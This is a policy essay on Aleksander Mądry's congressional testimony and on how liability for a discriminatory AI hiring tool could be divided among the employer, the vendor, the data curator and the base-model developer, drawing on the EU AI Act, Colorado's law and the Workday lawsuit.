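Testing a finished hiring tool can show that it treats some applicants unfairly, but someone still has to fix the tool and answer to the people it rejected. In his written statement to Congress, Mądry asked who should take the blame and fix the problem if the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, found a company's AI-powered hiring policy discriminatory. He listed four possibilities: the employer, the company that sold it the tool, the curator of the data behind the tool, and the developer of the base model.

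### What each company can know and fix

The employer decides whether to use the tool and how much weight to give its scores. It knows who applied and whom it rejected, so it can compare results for different groups and have recruiters reread some of the rejected applications. It can also drop the tool. It can't see how its suppliers trained their models, and it can't retrain them.

The seller knows which components it bought. It can test them together, change a scoring rule or replace a supplier. If it has many customers, it may notice a pattern that no single employer has enough applicants to see. But Cen and her co-authors point out that the seller may not know who supplied its suppliers.

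The data curator is best placed to know where the data came from and which people it leaves out. But correcting a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it until somebody retrains them, and the curator may not know which companies used the data.

The base model's developer can correct a flaw for every product at once. But it probably knows the least about this employer, and a change that helps the hiring tool could cause problems in the podcast app.

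Mądry's question covers both who is to blame and who should repair the harm, and these could be different companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) separates four responses to a harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it, and reducing it before it occurs. In the test case, the employer can stop the harm today by switching off the tool, but the base model's developer may need months to correct the flaw. The seller could have prevented some of the harm by testing the tool before selling it. Any of the four companies might have to pay compensation, though the rejected applicant probably knows only the employer's name.

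### When everyone has been careful

Mądry warned that a layered system could perform badly "despite everyone involved fulfilling their duty of care", which is the legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming other people. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim usually has to show that somebody failed in that duty.

In a hypothetical case, the curator checks its data for errors, and the base model's developer runs the usual tests for bias. The seller tests its summariser on accurate transcripts, and the employer trains its recruiters to use the scores sensibly. The tool still marks down applicants with some accents, because the summariser can't handle their garbled transcripts. If a court finds that all four companies took reasonable care, an applicant who sues for negligence gets no compensation.

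One reply is that reasonable care should include testing the components together, so the seller in this example was careless. That standard would close part of the gap, but no seller can test every combination of inputs, and courts would have to decide how much testing is enough.

The warning is weaker for the case Mądry chose than for many others, because liability under American discrimination law doesn't always depend on carelessness. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group, such as people of one race or sex, unless it can show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Good intentions are no defence, and neither is having bought the tool from somebody else. Existing law therefore partly answers Mądry's question by making the employer responsible.

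Mądry's other hiring example, a tool biased against one high school, might fall outside this law. Where a person went to school isn't a protected characteristic, so the school's graduates would have to show that the bias disadvantaged a protected group, perhaps because most of the school's pupils were Black. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which makes the EEOC finding in the test case less likely. Applicants can still bring their own lawsuits.

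### What Mądry asked Congress to do

Mądry asked whether every company in the chain should have to meet a set of specifications or disclose its design process. He didn't answer in his statement or at the hearing. He wrote only that policymakers would have to deal with such questions, probably soon.

A specification could set a maximum error rate for a summariser, including on bad transcripts, and a buyer could rely on it without understanding the model. With disclosure, the buyer could learn that two of its models were trained on the same data, but would then have to work out what that meant for its product. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and his co-authors examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as ways of regulating AI. They warned that lawyers may propose rules that are technically impossible, and that computer scientists may propose fixes that are infeasible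 or illegal.

Mądry's recommendations were more general, and he did not assign them to particular layers of the chain. He wanted the highest priority to go to mitigating and monitoring the risks of AI, and gave auditing as an example of monitoring. He also wanted policy, technology and education to help users check the output of large AI systems, and called for rethinking what guarantees, if any, such systems can provide.

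When Nancy Mace asked at the hearing whether AI was advancing too fast, Mądry said that the country could moderate innovation without stifling it, and that profit-driven companies had to acknowledge their responsibilities. Mace's opening statement, written by ChatGPT, had called for a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable.

Gerald Connolly pointed out that Congress had been very reluctant to regulate social media, and asked why AI would be any different. Mądry called regulation "a very important tool" but warned against rushing into it, adding that even rushed rules might come too late for such a fast-moving technology. He wanted the government to start by asking companies what they were doing and why, what objectives they had set for their algorithms, how anyone would know whether they had met those objectives, and how the public could influence them. Connolly replied that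 he "wouldn't bet the farm" on rapid federal regulation. Mądry said this was exactly what worried him, so they should have whatever conversations they could now.

This is a reasonable first step for a legislature that knows little about an industry, but it does little for the rejected applicant. Mądry didn't say what should happen if a company gave a vague or false answer. His questions also suit a company that chooses an objective for its own product, but in the test case, the base model's developer could truthfully reply that it had no objective concerning job applicants.

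Mądry told Ro Khanna that the country shouldn't leave AI to Silicon Valley, by which he meant that the government should do more to advance and adopt the technology itself. He had already told Stephen Lynch, a Democrat from Massachusetts, that agencies would learn best by applying AI to their own problems. A government with that experience would probably ask companies better questions.

### The other witnesses

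According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, Eric Schmidt offered three rules for online platforms: they should know where their content comes from, know who their users are, and publish how their algorithms work and be held to it. Otherwise he trusted American companies and universities to build something close to what the country wanted, and told members they could then "work on the edges where you have misuse". But every company in the chain behind a biased hiring tool may be using its component as intended, so the tool isn't an obvious case of misuse. Schmidt's rule about publishing algorithms is also open to Mądry's objection that nobody can yet explain why a large model produces a particular answer.

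Scott Crowder of IBM wanted companies to govern themselves well. He said each should appoint a senior official for AI ethics and set up an ethics board, as IBM had, and the industry should agree on good practice for reducing bias. He accepted that countries would also need suitable regulation, but didn't say what it should contain. An ethics board can stop its own company from selling a bad product, but it has no authority over the company's suppliers.

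Merve Hickok asked Congress to legislate now. She had once been responsible for recruitment technology at Bank of America Merrill Lynch, so she knew the test case from the buyer's side. She wanted safeguards from the design stage onward, and she wanted both the organisations that build AI systems and those that use them to be accountable for the results. She also feared that one system's mistake would become another system's input and lock people out of jobs, housing and credit. Her concern is close to Mądry's worry about layers, although his was about components inside one product rather than separate decisions about one person.

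### Mądry's later proposals

After the hearing, Mace and Connolly each sent Mądry written questions. The printed record includes the questions but not his replies. That May, he published a lightly edited selection of the replies as *Aleksander's Congressional Q&A* on the blog *Thoughts on AI Policy*. Sarah Cen, Aspen Hopkins, Isabella Struckman and Luis Videgaray wrote *Three proposals for regulating AI*, which the blog published in August 2023. Mądry was not a co-author. In September, he co-wrote a post on how much access an auditor needs to an AI system, which takes up one of his recommendations to the House.

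He was more specific in June 2023, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on human rights and the law. He described how AI could damage public debate through automated fraud, faked records and persuasion by bots that pose as friends. In a footnote, he disclosed that he was on leave from MIT at OpenAI and said he spoke only for himself.

In that statement, Mądry suggested requiring labels on AI-generated content that consumers see. He admitted that somebody would have to decide how much AI involvement should trigger the label, and that people might learn to ignore the labels as they do cookie notices. He also suggested incentives or mandates for tools that show where content came from, such as watermarks, which are hidden signals an AI provider puts into its output.

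Mądry's most demanding idea, modeled on laws against money laundering, was to require providers of sufficiently capable AI services to identify their clients, watch for suspicious activity, and report it to agencies such as the FBI. This would give those providers a clear duty, but he meant it to deter criminals, and an employer screening applicants would look like an ordinary client. A supply chain would also complicate the scheme, because the base model's developer can identify the vendor that buys access to its model but may know nothing about the vendor's customers.

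None of these proposals divides liability among the four companies in the test case.

### How lawmakers and courts have divided the duties

Connolly ended the 2023 hearing by suggesting that Congress might learn from Europe, if only what to avoid. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to giving each layer its own duties. It classes most AI systems for screening job applicants as high-risk. The seller of such a tool is normally the "provider" and must show that it meets requirements for accuracy, robustness and data governance before putting it on the market. The employer is the "deployer" and must use the tool as instructed, assign people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. The employer will need help from its suppliers to answer, and explanations can lose accuracy as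 they pass along the supply chain.

The developer of the base model has separate duties, which have applied to new models since August 2025. It must publish a summary of its training data and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the duty to inform those companies, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. A vendor that uses a smaller open model may therefore get less information from its developer.

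A vendor that fine-tunes a base model could become responsible for it as a model provider too, but the European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few hiring vendors would come near that. An employer also takes on the duties of the tool's provider if it sells the tool under its own name or substantially modifies it.

The EU largely answers yes to both parts of Mądry's question about specifications and disclosure. Specifications apply mostly to the finished product, and disclosure mostly to the base model. The data curator has the least explicit role. The seller is responsible for the quality of the data it uses to train its tool, and may need a contract to get the necessary information from the curator.

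The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that, although the act requires monitoring after release, it still concentrates on what developers can show before release, for a purpose they have already defined. This is a particular problem for a layered product, because a supplier can change the base model after the seller has finished its assessment.

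In the United States, most of the new law has come from the states. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. In 2024, Colorado had passed one of the broadest acts. As passed, the act would have required developers and deployers of systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including hiring, to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The hiring tool's seller would have had to tell the employer about the tool's training data, its limits and how to monitor it. The employer would have had to assess the tool's impact and give rejected applicants a way to appeal. The act was less clear about a base model that nobody had designed for hiring.

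Under Colorado's approach, both companies could use reasonable care and the tool could still discriminate, which is the problem Mądry warned about. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act, so it gave applicants no new right to sue. The legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026.

American courts have had to apply older laws to companies that sell hiring tools. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and been rejected every time. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let much of the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly given it the job of screening and rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she allowed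 other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

The agent theory would apply to the seller in Mądry's test case if the seller's tool rejects applicants or ranks them in a way that decides who gets an interview. It probably would not apply to the supplier of the speech-to-text model or the developer of the base model, because no employer gave them a hiring decision to make. The employer would also remain liable, so the applicant could sue both the employer and the seller.

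Federal politicians want a single national standard, partly because state laws conflict. The Fulcrum reports that two major proposals appeared within days of each other in March 2026, and that it is still not always clear who is responsible when AI makes a biased hiring recommendation.

### Whom to regulate

The case for regulating upstream companies is partly practical, because there are few of them, they have money and expertise, and a correction at the top can reach every product below. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that those best able to protect and compensate victims should be responsible for preventing malicious harms, since a victim who can sue only a small, hostile actor will probably recover nothing. It recommends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, for developers and some deployers when the harm comes from attacks on critical infrastructure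 or from weapons such as biological ones. This reasoning applies less to a biased hiring tool, because the employer and the seller usually have the means to pay, and the base model's developer can't foresee every use of its model.

The newsletter Hyperdimensional adds a historical argument. American law has eliminated or severely limited the liability of railways, telephone networks, electricity suppliers and internet companies when somebody misuses their services to injure another person. Without that protection, suppliers of services that everyone needs would face claims over nearly everything people did with them. But Hyperdimensional also points out that these companies remain subject to other laws, including civil rights law, which is at issue in the test case. The comparison is also weak because a base model, unlike electricity, can affect which applicant an employer prefers.

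Placing duties downstream puts them on the companies that know how they are using AI. The employer can see the applicants, and it chose to automate the decision. If it is liable, it has a reason to demand better tools, and its suppliers have a reason to provide them. But it may have no way to make its suppliers comply. RUSI observes that users at the end of the chain may lack both the technical visibility and the bargaining power to get answers from upstream suppliers, while each supplier can reasonably say that it is only one link.

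The App Association, a trade group for small software companies, proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company knows and how far it can reduce the risk. This fits the test case well, but it also suits the group's members, who mostly build on other companies' models and would like those companies to take on more of the duties. A rule based on knowledge could also reward ignorance, unless it covers what a company should have found out.

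A third approach is to regulate the company as a whole instead of its models or their uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published such a proposal for developers of the most advanced systems, and it counts five to ten of them in the United States. Inspectors would look at how a company manages risk across all its work, including unreleased models that it uses internally. That makes sense for dangers such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, which may arise before anyone builds a product. But this approach wouldn't cover the hiring vendor, and a well-run developer could still supply a model that disadvantages some applicants.

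Contracts can move much of the cost of a harm away from the company the law makes responsible. Cen and colleagues warned in 2023 that a dominant supplier could push liability downstream through terms of service that its customers can't negotiate. A hiring vendor might have to accept the base model with no promise about its accuracy, and agree to cover the supplier's legal costs if an applicant sues. The vendor could try to pass the same terms on to the employer. A large employer might refuse, but a small one would probably sign, and could then end up paying even though it has the least power to fix the model.

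Contracts between companies can't normally take away an applicant's own right to sue under discrimination law, so they matter most after the applicant wins. Lawmakers could let the applicant claim from the employer or the seller without tracing the fault, and let whichever company paid recover a share from a supplier whose component contributed to the fault. They would have to stop suppliers from excluding that right of recovery in their terms, and require them to keep the records needed to prove such a claim. The EU's AI Act already does part of this by requiring the seller of a high-risk system and many of its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the seller needs.

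A company that built every component itself would have nobody else to blame, and its teams could fix a fault without negotiating with outsiders. But a market of such companies would leave employers with fewer suppliers to choose from.
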